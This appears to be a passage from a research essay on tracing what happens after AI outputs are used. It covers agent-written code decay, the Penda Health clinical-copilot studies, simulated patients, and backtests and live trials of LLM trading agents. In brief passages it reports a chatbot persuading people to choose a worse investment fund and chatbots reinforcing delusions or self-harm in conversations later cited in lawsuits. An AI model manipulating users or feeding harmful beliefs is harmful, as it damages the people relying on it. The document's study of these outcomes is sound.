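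Finally, nobody assigned the tasks at random. Developers may give agents small, well-specified jobs, which would make the agents' record look better than if they did the same work as humans. Projects also differ in how carefully they review changes. Some of the open-source projects merge many pull requests with no review, while the company that Tran and colleagues studied reviews changes centrally, which may help explain why so few AI changes needed reverting there.

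Taken together, the studies suggest that agent code is not thrown out much more often than human code, but that it may need more small repairs and cost more to run. The finding on repairs is the weaker of these two, because it depends mainly on an estimate from Xia and Miller with a wide interval, and Sawada and colleagues found the reverse. Xia and Miller's study deserves more weight because it is larger, covers newer agents and includes edits to existing files.

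### Reproducing later failures in advance

The builder of a closed environment can measure more than whether code passes its tests. Tran and colleagues took 50 C++ functions with known inefficiencies, deleted their contents and had a coding agent rewrite them. They then measured the processor instructions and memory each new version used, scoring it 1 if it improved on the original, 0.5 if it matched it and 0 if it was worse. Naming the specific inefficiencies to avoid raised the average score from 0.294 to 0.385, which is still below the 0.5 given for matching the original. The method shows how developers can test before release for inefficiencies discovered in production.

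Engineers can also record production traffic and replay it to a new version of the program. For the billing service, they would save a month of customer requests and the payment provider's replies, feed them to a patched copy, and compare its behaviour with the old version's. A recording that includes the first of the month would also include the slow replies that the company's fake provider never gave.

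Replay has trouble when the new code does something the old code didn't. The patch sends a second charge after a timeout, which the old version never did, so the recording contains no reply and the engineers have to invent one. They will miss the fault if they make the fake provider accept every charge and check only whether the invoice ends up paid, but they will find it if they add up what each customer paid. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation has a similar limit, because the users in its old conversations were answering the old model. None of the five studies above measured how many later bug fixes replay would have prevented.

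Researchers can also replay a project's history. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan to draw on a dataset of 628,000 past issues, return each project to its state before the human fix, and have agents write their own fixes. They will then compare technical debt in the human and agent versions over successive releases. They have published the design but no results. One weakness is that the later issues in a project's history are about the human code, so nobody reported the bugs that the agent's version would have caused.

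*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by making agents extend their own code. An agent writes a program from scratch, then receives a series of new requirements to add to it, with no memory of earlier conversations and no access to the tests. One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. The first version only has to handle Python. Later steps add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic corrections, then three more languages. An agent that builds Python into every part of its first version will have to rewrite much of it at the second step and again at the fifth.

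Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models on the benchmark's 36 problems, which are divided into 196 steps called checkpoints. No model completed a whole problem without failing a test. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. Those tests include ones from earlier steps, so an early mistake can cause failures at every later checkpoint. GPT-5.5 passed all the tests for the newest step at 28.1% of checkpoints, and all the core tests, which cover what the specification explicitly asks for, at 66.8%.

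Error handling got worse as the programs grew. The pass rate on tests of how a program behaves when something fails dropped from 80.1% to 62.2%, while the pass rate on hidden tests of ordinary functions fell only from 62.7% to 57.7%. The decline in error handling matters for cases like the billing patch, which was wrong only in how it handled a failure.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code itself decayed. Their measure of "structural erosion" is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function f gets a mass:

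mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

CC(f) is the cyclomatic complexity of function f, which counts the independent paths through it, and SLOC(f) is its number of lines of code. Erosion is the share of the total mass of all functions that comes from functions with a complexity above 10.

For example, suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 30 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 30 × 10 = 300 and each small one has 3 × 4 = 12, so the erosion is 300 / 420, or about 0.71. Most of the models averaged between 0.64 and 0.76. GPT-5.5 did best at 0.49.

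Erosion rose in 77% of the runs, and agent code was about twice as eroded as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. Prompts that asked for good quality produced cleaner code at the start, but the code then decayed at the same rate, and the agents passed slightly fewer tests.

These results probably overstate the decay in a well-run project. The benchmark excludes problems that agents could solve in one go, nobody reviewed the code between steps, and the human comparison comes from project histories, not from people attempting the same problems. The benchmark may be fairly realistic for projects that merge agent code without review. The results don't include GPT-6 Astra or other recent models.

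It is still unclear how well erosion predicts failures in real use. To find out, researchers would need to check whether the models with the highest erosion in the benchmark also write the code that later needs the most bug fixes. The field studies can't show this because they group code by product or pool all AI code together, and the models behind a product change every few months.

### Failures that remain out of reach

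SlopCodeBench simulates changing requirements, but all of its changes were written in advance. In real projects, requirements often change because of how people use the software. For example, customers who were charged twice might ask for a page that lists every charge, and a regulator might require refunds within a week. A benchmark designer could write either requirement, but would first have to guess that customers would be charged twice.

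Unusual loads are easier to simulate in principle, since a load test can send a program a thousand times its normal traffic, but it is hard to know which combination of events to try. The billing patch would pass a test with heavy traffic and a fast provider, and another with a slow provider that answered just before the timeout.

The hardest failures involve systems that nobody modelled. Suppose an engineer repairs the billing patch so that every retry reuses the original request number, but the provider deletes request numbers after 24 hours. An outage stops the billing service for two days, and when the service recovers it retries its unconfirmed charges. The provider has deleted their request numbers, so it treats the retries as new and charges the customers again. Both systems have worked as designed, and a closed environment would catch the fault only if its fake provider also deleted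 old numbers.

A simulation also holds the people who work with the code fixed. Xia and Miller argue that agents let teams produce code faster than reviewers can read it, so a patch that a careful reviewer would have caught this year may get through next year. Testing the patch against the same simulated reviewer both years would miss that change.

Engineers can add failures like these to a test environment once someone has traced them, and an AI developer can trace some of them in its own merged code.

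## Medical advice and what happens to the patient

Medicine has no equivalent of a version-control system to record what happens after advice is given. A patient who gets worse after bad advice may return to the same clinic, try another, buy something at a pharmacy or just wait. The clinic will know about a return visit but perhaps not the other outcomes, and the company whose model gave the advice will usually learn about none of them.

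Perhaps for that reason, researchers have mostly studied the advice itself. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam et al., 2026) cites a review of more than 760 studies of language models in health. The studies concentrated on accuracy and paid too little attention to safety and usefulness in practice. AI Consult, a tool for clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya, is unusual because researchers have measured both the quality of care and what happened to patients afterward. In a 2025 study, physicians rated the records of visits with and without the tool. In a later trial, researchers also followed the patients for two weeks.

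### The first Penda study

Penda runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and treats everything from colds to chest pain. AI Consult works inside the clinic's electronic records. When the officer moves on from a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A green mark means no concern, yellow means a comment the officer can open, and red means a serious warning the officer has to acknowledge before continuing. The officer still makes every decision.

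In an example from OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), an officer had diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis, but the patient's blood test also showed signs of anaemia. AI Consult pointed this out, and the officer added iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers visits to 15 of the clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. The study's total of 39,849 visits seems to be a mistake, because its tables add up to 39,579. OpenAI's account lists 20,859 visits for the group with the tool, while the tables list 20,589, so someone probably swapped two digits.

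A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the patient history, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

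These gains started small, with a 4% reduction in treatment errors in February that could have been chance. Clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, so Penda began coaching them and showed each one how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell from 35–40% to 20% in the group with the tool. In the other group, where the software ran without showing its alerts, the share stayed at about 40%.

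The ratings are fairly noisy process measures. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance would produce (Fleiss' kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The physicians also saw only the notes, which the tool made longer, at about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study. Some of the improvement may therefore be in what clinicians wrote down rather than in what they did, although the physicians also found fewer wrong prescriptions.

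Korom and colleagues repeated the ratings with two OpenAI models as graders. The estimated reduction in treatment errors was 22% with GPT-4.1 and 19% with o3, compared with 13% with physicians. They suggest this may be because a language model had already checked these notes during the visit. Clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model rates highly, in which case grading the same notes with a similar model would overstate the tool's benefit. A developer that grades its model's advice with a related model could have the same problem.

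### How many errors hurt anyone

The study's figures also allow a rough estimate of P(harm | flag), if a physician's finding of a treatment error counts as the flag. The 12.7% reduction in treatment errors amounted to one fewer error for every 13.9 visits, or about 7 fewer per 100 visits. The physicians must therefore have found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool.

Penda's staff phone patients eight days after a visit. Of those they reached, 4.3% in the group without the tool were not feeling better, against 3.8% in the group with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if every patient who felt no better had received a faulty treatment, more than nine in ten patients with a treatment error would have felt better by the time of the call. The rest would be 4.3 out of 57, or about 7.5%.

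This estimate assumes that the patients who answered the phone were like the roughly 60% who didn't. It also covers only one kind of harm. A patient can feel better after a week and still have high blood pressure that the physician missed, or have taken an unnecessary antibiotic that contributes to resistance. Still, patients in this study usually didn't notice a physician's "error", so it is hard to convert a 13% drop in errors into a number of people helped.

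Patients' behaviour can also be a worse guide to the quality of care than an expert's opinion of the notes. In an analysis they ran after seeing the data, Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate medicine sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. They think patients judged the visit partly by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A developer that counted not seeking care elsewhere as a success would be rewarding bad prescriptions.

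Penda's staff also filed 12 safety reports during the study, five about the group without the tool and seven about the group with it. Two of the reports were about patients who died. One was a young adult with chest pain and a racing heart, whose clinician did not have the tool. The software, running silently, had produced several red alerts that called for a closer examination. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, seen by a clinician in the group with the tool during its first month. The software had recommended giving oxygen, but the alerts didn't display reliably at that stage, and it's unclear whether the clinician saw them.

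Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice had caused harm. They could check because Penda held both the record of each alert and the report of what happened to the patient. But a report exists only if staff learned of a problem and thought it might relate to Penda's care, so harms that surfaced at another hospital could be missing. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

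### What the randomised trial found

The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with the tool (52) or without it (51). Patients did not know which group their officer was in. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

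Research assistants, who also did not know which group each patient was in, phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. They lost touch with only about 1% of patients, far fewer than in the first study. The main outcome was treatment failure, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or hospital care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed each reported event and decided whether it counted. The outcome therefore still depended partly on expert judgement, but the experts were now judging what had happened to the patient after the visit.

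The panel also rated the notes of 2,000 visits, and the improvement from the first study appeared again. The odds that the panel would find the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it. The odds were 1.71 times as high for an appropriate treatment plan and 1.68 times as high for a comprehensive note. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.

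The patients' results were much less clear. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the group with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0%). But after adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

News coverage could have left readers with different impressions of the result. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw failure rates of 2.2% and 2.0%, while NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in failures. Both correctly added that the difference was not statistically significant.

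The reversal probably occurred because the trial randomised officers rather than patients. Each officer sees the patients of particular clinics, so the two groups had different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13% respectively. If patients at some clinics are sicker, or more likely to come back, a raw comparison of the groups partly reflects those differences between clinics.

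An invented example with two clinics shows how far this can go.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both together | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

The tool reduces failures at both clinics, but the group with the tool does worse overall because most of its patients attend the clinic where failures are common. Adjustment largely removes this effect by comparing patients within the same clinic. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal or give failure rates for each clinic, so this account is plausible but unconfirmed. With about 50 officers in each group, a few who treat unusually ill patients could also have shifted the total.

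The adjusted estimate is still the better guide because the clinic mix was so uneven. Adjusting for patient details such as age and diagnosis moved it a little further in the tool's favour, to 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). The estimates also favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

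### What the trial cannot exclude

In absolute terms, the adjusted result is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A reduction of five per 1,000 would mean about 2,000 fewer treatment failures across Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year, at a cost of four US cents per patient for the model. The data are also compatible with no benefit or a very small harm.

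Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. A halving was optimistic for a tool that only gives advice, and a trial of this size would usually miss a reduction of a quarter. Bilal Mateen, a co-author who works at PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The trial provides even less evidence about rare, severe harm. Fourteen patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the other went to hospital or died, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary, but they also warn that finding no difference is not evidence that care is equally safe with and without the tool. The warning deserves more weight than the summary, because if the tool caused one extra death in every 5,000 visits,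 the trial would have included about one such death.

### Why better notes may not have meant better health

One reason, according to another co-author, Alastair Denniston, in the University of Birmingham's announcement, is that much of primary care deals with illnesses that clear up on their own, so better decisions make little difference to how patients feel afterwards. About 60% of the trial's patients had a fever or an infection. When 98% of patients do well without the tool, it can only help the remaining 2%, and some of those would have done badly whatever the officer decided.

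Two weeks may also be too short to reveal a missed diagnosis. NPR describes a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, who saw a four-month-old boy for a fever and a stuffy nose. AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur and referred him, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, his cold might well have cleared within 14 days, and a study like this one would have recorded a successful visit.

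But longer follow-up would help only if the tool changed the decisions that matter in the long run, and there was little sign of that in the trial. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults with the tool and 5.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Among patients with a high fever, they prescribed antibiotics to 76% with the tool and 79% without. Malnourished children were no more likely to get a diagnosis or a referral with the tool.

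These results don't fit easily with the large improvement in ratings. The panel may have rewarded fuller notes more than different care. However, spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, so officers probably did prescribe somewhat differently. Some of the subgroups were also small (the antibiotic comparison covered only 315 patients).

Officers also ignored a lot of advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the tool's outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officers' response was unjustified in 72% of cases. Penda had coached clinicians to act on alerts during the main part of the first study, but the trial added no such incentives. A developer who graded only the alerts would have missed most of this problem,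 because the advice was usually good.

The control group may also have performed better than usual. Until 18 April, 57 Penda clinicians had the tool, and Korom and colleagues found that they learned to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared. Some of them probably became control officers in the trial a few days later. Officers in the two groups shared clinics and could swap ideas, and a configuration error briefly gave some control officers access to the tool. All of this would make the two groups look more alike.

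The trial can't separate these explanations, but it does limit how much a developer should infer from expert ratings. For one tool in one well-run network of clinics, odds ratios of about 1.7 on the process measures accompanied a change in treatment failure that could be anything from a large reduction to a slight increase. Both studies lean towards a small benefit to patients, but neither can rule out no benefit.

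### People asking about their own symptoms

At Penda, a trained officer stood between the model and the patient. People who ask a chatbot about a headache decide for themselves what to tell it and what to do with the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or what they already knew. Participants read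 a scenario, imagined that it was happening to them, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered.

When the models received the full scenario and answered alone, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as these participants, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

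Information was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, well below their score when they had the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 the participant's first message left out important details. Participants supplied more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Second, many participants left the right condition out of their final answer even when the model had named it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct, and participants were little better than chance at picking the correct ones.

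Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A grader who knew the scenario would catch the mistake in the second transcript, but one who didn't would have to recognize from the participant's message alone that the headache might be an emergency.

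Ordinary medical benchmarks did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and the models usually scored above the 60% pass mark for humans. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

### Replacing the participants with simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then reran the experiment with a language model in place of each participant. They gave the simulated patient a scenario and the two questions, and told it to consult another model before answering. They ran each combination of model and scenario ten times, for 300 conversations in total.

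| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real participant using a model | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

The simulated patients lost some information, since they named a relevant condition much less often than the models alone. But they chose the right response about as often as the models did, and far more often than real participants, which suggests that they mostly adopted the model's recommendation. Real participants hesitated, forgot, disagreed or picked a different suggestion.

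A simulation that overstates success could still be useful if it showed which cases cause trouble. Bean and colleagues used a linear regression to test whether the scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were also easy for real ones. A coefficient of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a scenario, real people also scored 10 points higher on average, and 0 would mean no relation. For choosing the right response, the coefficients were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation gave no useful indication of where people would fail.

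Each coefficient is based on ten scenarios and has a wide margin of error. The spread of the scores also lowers the first set of coefficients. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated patients chose the right response either every time or never, while real participants' results varied much more. A line fitted to such data will have a slope below 1 even if the simulation ranks the scenarios fairly well. This doesn't explain the second set, where there is no relation.

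A simulated patient that, for example, left out symptoms the way real people do might do better. Its builders would need data like Bean and colleagues' to know what people leave out and how often, and would have to check the simulated patient against new participants. Researchers have run into related problems with simulated users outside medicine.

The study's largest limit is that its participants were paid £2.25 to act out symptoms they didn't have. A person in real pain might describe it more carefully, or might panic and call an ambulance at once, so it's hard to guess whether real patients would do better or worse. The study also measured success against answers the doctors had agreed on. Since nobody was ill, it could record what participants said they would do, but not whether the advice affected anyone's health.

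The models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether real users would benefit. A newer model that asks good follow-up questions could fix part of the first loss, where people leave out symptoms. The second loss, where people are given the right answer and don't use it, looks harder for a model to fix. Penda's medically trained officers also left much good advice unused.

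### Mental-health harm

In mental health, the conversation itself may cause harm by reinforcing a delusion or dependence, so logs are more informative than they are for a toothache. A person may write to a chatbot every night for weeks, describing their mood, sleep and plans in detail, sometimes more openly than they would to a doctor. A grader can see whether the model encouraged a belief that the television was sending secret messages, or gave someone precise instructions for self-harm. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues use a similar case to explain why safety is separate from accuracy, since details that could help a person self-harm may be correct.

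Developers count bad replies, as OpenAI does with its Deployment Simulation. But the resulting rates don't show how many people got sicker, or whether one vulnerable person received most of those replies.

Logs are also an unreliable record of a person's condition. Someone in a manic episode may write that they have never felt better. When a person stops writing, the log doesn't show whether they recovered, switched to another chatbot, went into hospital or died.

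Families, by contrast, often know what happened. After a suicide, relatives may find the conversations on a phone or computer. Several families have sued chatbot companies, and court papers made parts of the conversations public. These cases can show that a particular failure is possible and give a developer a conversation to turn into a test. They can't be used to estimate how common the failure is, because a case becomes public this way only if someone finds the conversation, connects it to the death and is willing to sue. The lawsuits also leave out people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide.

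Clinicians may notice a pattern sooner if several patients arrive with delusions that grew during long conversations with a chatbot. But they have to ask about chatbot use first, and they can't pass on what they learn without the patient's consent. They also rarely know which model or version the patient used, so the developer would struggle to trace the report to anything it could change.

Even complete logs and medical records wouldn't be enough to tell whether a chatbot caused harm. People who are lonely or already becoming ill may turn to a chatbot for that reason, so heavy users could have worse mental health even if the chatbot harmed no one. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to measure wellbeing before and after a period of use, ideally with users randomly assigned to different versions of the model. The Penda trial had that kind of design for treatment failure, but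 it wasn't built to answer this question. About 13% of its patients had a neurological or psychiatric diagnosis, and its main outcome combined all illnesses. The researchers also properly excluded anyone whose mental state left them unable to consent, which would probably rule out someone in an acute psychotic episode.

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, describe monitoring real health outcomes after release as a long-term goal. They expect complaints and reports of serious incidents to be insufficient on their own, and they name privacy and the separation of data between organisations as obstacles. Penda could connect an alert to a death because the same clinics held both records. When a person talks to a chatbot at home, the developer has the conversation and a hospital may have the diagnosis, but neither has a routine way to link the two.

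## Financial advice and trading results

It is hard to tell from an account's return whether financial advice was good, because other things that move the market usually affect the return much more than the advice does. The results of financial advice should otherwise be the easiest to track, since brokers and banks record every trade, fee and balance to the cent and could share those records with an AI developer if the customer agreed.

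### How long a bad result takes to show

Suppose investors who follow a chatbot's advice trail a benchmark, such as a fund that holds the whole market, by an average of 1 percentage point a year. Suppose also that the yearly gap between an account and the benchmark has a standard deviation of 10 points, which is plausible for someone who owns a handful of stocks. In any one year, the account could easily beat the benchmark by 9 points or trail it by 11.

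Averaging over T years shrinks the noise to 10/√T points. Researchers usually treat an effect as real only if it is about twice as large as the noise, so they need 1 = 2 × 10/√T, or

T = (2 × 10 / 1)² = 400 years.

Even 400 years of results would give only a 50% chance of detecting the loss, because luck would push the measured gap below the threshold half the time. Daily records don't help. An average day's loss is about 250 times smaller than a year's, but a day's noise is only about 16 times smaller, so 250 daily figures estimate the average loss no more precisely than one yearly figure does.

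A developer with millions of users might hope to make up for this with numbers, since 400 accounts with independent luck would provide as much evidence in one year. But people who follow the same advice own similar things. If the yearly gaps of any two accounts have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average gap across N accounts is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N),

where σ is the 10 points. More accounts shrink only the second term. With ρ = 0.5, a million accounts are worth about as much as two independent ones, and the developer still needs 200 years.

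The time needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size. Advice that lowers returns by 10 percentage points a year would take about four years to detect, while some trading agents lose money so fast that a few weeks are enough.

### Harms that need no waiting

Suppose the lost percentage point comes from a fund that charges 1.1% a year when another fund tracks the same index for 0.1%. A grader can find the entire loss by comparing the two funds' fees, but detecting it from their returns would take centuries.

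In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg tested whether a chatbot could persuade people to choose a worse investment. Participants in an online experiment chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every case. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants knew that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Because one fund was always better, the researchers could measure the harm by counting the participants who chose the worse fund, without market data.

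A wrong tax rule is just as easy to check. If a chatbot tells a British saver that she can put £30,000 into ISAs (tax-free savings accounts) this year, anyone can look up the £20,000 limit. Spotting unsuitable risk takes a little more judgement and some facts about the client, which people often leave out of their questions. But a retired man who needs his savings next year shouldn't put them all into one stock, and that is true on the day he asks. If a chatbot tells him to do it and the stock doubles, a developer that learned only from returns would reward the chatbot for terrible advice.

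Most arguments about investment advice are harder to settle this way, because they concern which stocks to buy, when to sell and how much to trade. Researchers use past prices for these questions instead.

### Backtests and what the model remembers

A backtest runs a trading strategy on past prices. For each day, a program gives the strategy the information an investor could have had at the time, records its orders and calculates the profit from the prices that followed. A backtest can cover decades and has real outcomes, while simulated users and tool simulators can only predict what would have happened.

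A backtest works only if each trade uses only information that was available at the time. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule that buys a stock after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. When the program matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When the program released each headline only after its minute of publication and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.067% per trade. The first version had traded at the closing price on news that came out after the close.

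Even with careful timestamps, a language model's test results can be distorted by leakage, because its training data may include information about the test period. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, and the 95% interval included zero.

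Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, tried to measure how much a model's memory of past markets inflates trading results. They ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. They tested the agents on a half-year in 2021 and another in 2024, when the market rose by similar amounts (13.8% and 13.4%). All five agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in 2024. When the team altered the inputs, for example by using random prices or changing earnings reports, the agents kept 69% to 82% of their predictions, which suggests that they were partly repeating what they had memorized.

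Two half-years are a small sample, and Li, Zeng and colleagues were also promoting their own trading method. The agents' returns fell by half or more, well short of the paper's claim that they evaporate. But Wang's result for a much newer model makes memory hard to dismiss as the cause.

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) points out two problems with the obvious remedy of testing only on dates after the model's training data end. The test period may be too short to separate skill from chance, and the vendor's stated cutoff may not match what the model retains, so even a long test may measure memory.

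One option is to run the long test anyway and ask whether its bias raises or lowers the results. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces FINSABER, a backtest that covers 2004 to 2024 and includes companies that later left the stock market. The paper first repeats an earlier test of an agent called FinMem on Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023. FinMem's developers had reported a 62% gain while the shares fell 20%. In the repeat, the agent gained 20% with GPT-4o mini and 5% with GPT-4o.

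They then tested FinMem and another agent, FinAgent, on groups of five randomly chosen stocks over the two decades. Buying and holding the stocks returned 6.7% a year, compared with 4.5% for FinAgent and −0.1% for FinMem, even though any memory of the period should have helped the agents. Both agents use old models, so the result may not hold for current ones.

FinAgent did better on stocks that had recently risen, returning 14.0% a year against 9.9% for holding them. Li, Kim and colleagues estimated its alpha, the return left after subtracting what came from market exposure, at 6.6 percentage points a year. This doesn't rule out luck, because an agent with no skill would show an alpha at least this far from zero about a third of the time (p = 0.35).

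Wang's tests use newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but no flagship ones. Over 91 runs in rising, falling and crashing markets, no agent earned a statistically significant alpha. That is weak evidence on its own, because a year-long run would fail to detect even a fairly large amount of skill. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

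Wang also scored each decision against the same decision applied to a random stock from the same sector on the same day. This gives far more data than one final balance and cancels out much of the market's movement. The agents' average decision ranked at the 54th percentile, which Wang found to be no better than chance. Two of the models earned as much without headlines as with them.

Another fault of backtests is that simulated trades don't move prices. A real buyer uses up the cheapest offers first and then pays more. Wang adds an estimated cost for this, equal to the stock's daily volatility multiplied by the square root of the order's share of daily trading volume. For a stock that typically moves 2% a day, an order for 1% of the day's volume would cost an extra 2% × √0.01 = 0.2%. Wang's agents start with $100,000 and trade large US companies, so their added cost would be very small.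 The estimate gets much less reliable if thousands of people run the same agent.

### Trading on live prices

Live trading solves the memory problem because training data can't include future prices. Some live tests use real money, and others use a paper account, in which a broker or program simulates the trades at current prices. *Alpha Arena*, a contest by the startup Nof1, gives each model $10,000. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances from the contest's first season, in which models traded cryptocurrencies. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported on later contests with US technology stocks.

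Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe two groups of agents on their own company's platforms. Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Trading Loop*, report on a single paper-trading account.

| Source | What traded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ForkLog | Six models, cryptocurrencies, about two weeks in 2025 | Two made money; GPT-5 finished last with $4,126 |
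| ThinkAdvisor | Eight AI systems in four contests, two weeks | 6 of 32 results were profitable; about a third of the money was gone |
| Barton and colleagues, first group | 3,505 accounts with users' own money, memecoins, 21 days in 2026 | 16.2% made money; the median account lost about half its value |
| Barton and colleagues, second group | Mostly paper accounts, crypto exchange, from June 2026 | 41% of completed trades made money in a four-day comparison, against 50% for human traders |
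| Jia and colleagues | One paper account, US market, March to August 2026 | Up 34.5%, against 14.4% for an S&P 500 fund |

The losses in the first group are too large to be noise, but it's less clear how much the model contributed to them. The agents traded memecoins, which are joke cryptocurrencies with volatile prices, and paid a 2.3% fee on every swap. The platform also periodically eliminated the weakest coin. A person trading as often under those rules would probably have lost money too.

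In the second group, the settings around the model explained much of its behaviour. How much an agent borrowed depended heavily on a risk slider set by its user. The median agent borrowed to take positions five times its stake in both calm and volatile markets, and forced sales rose from 0.7% of positions in the calmest conditions to 4.3% in the most volatile. When Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations with several leading models, they couldn't tell the models apart by the quality of their decisions. *When Agents Trade* (2025), which compared agents in live stock and crypto markets, likewise found that the choice of model mattered less than the design of the agent around it.

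Jia and colleagues' account, the success in the table, beat the market by 20 points. But during that time it ran on fixed fallback rules instead of the language model's judgements, so its profit is not an outcome signal about the model.

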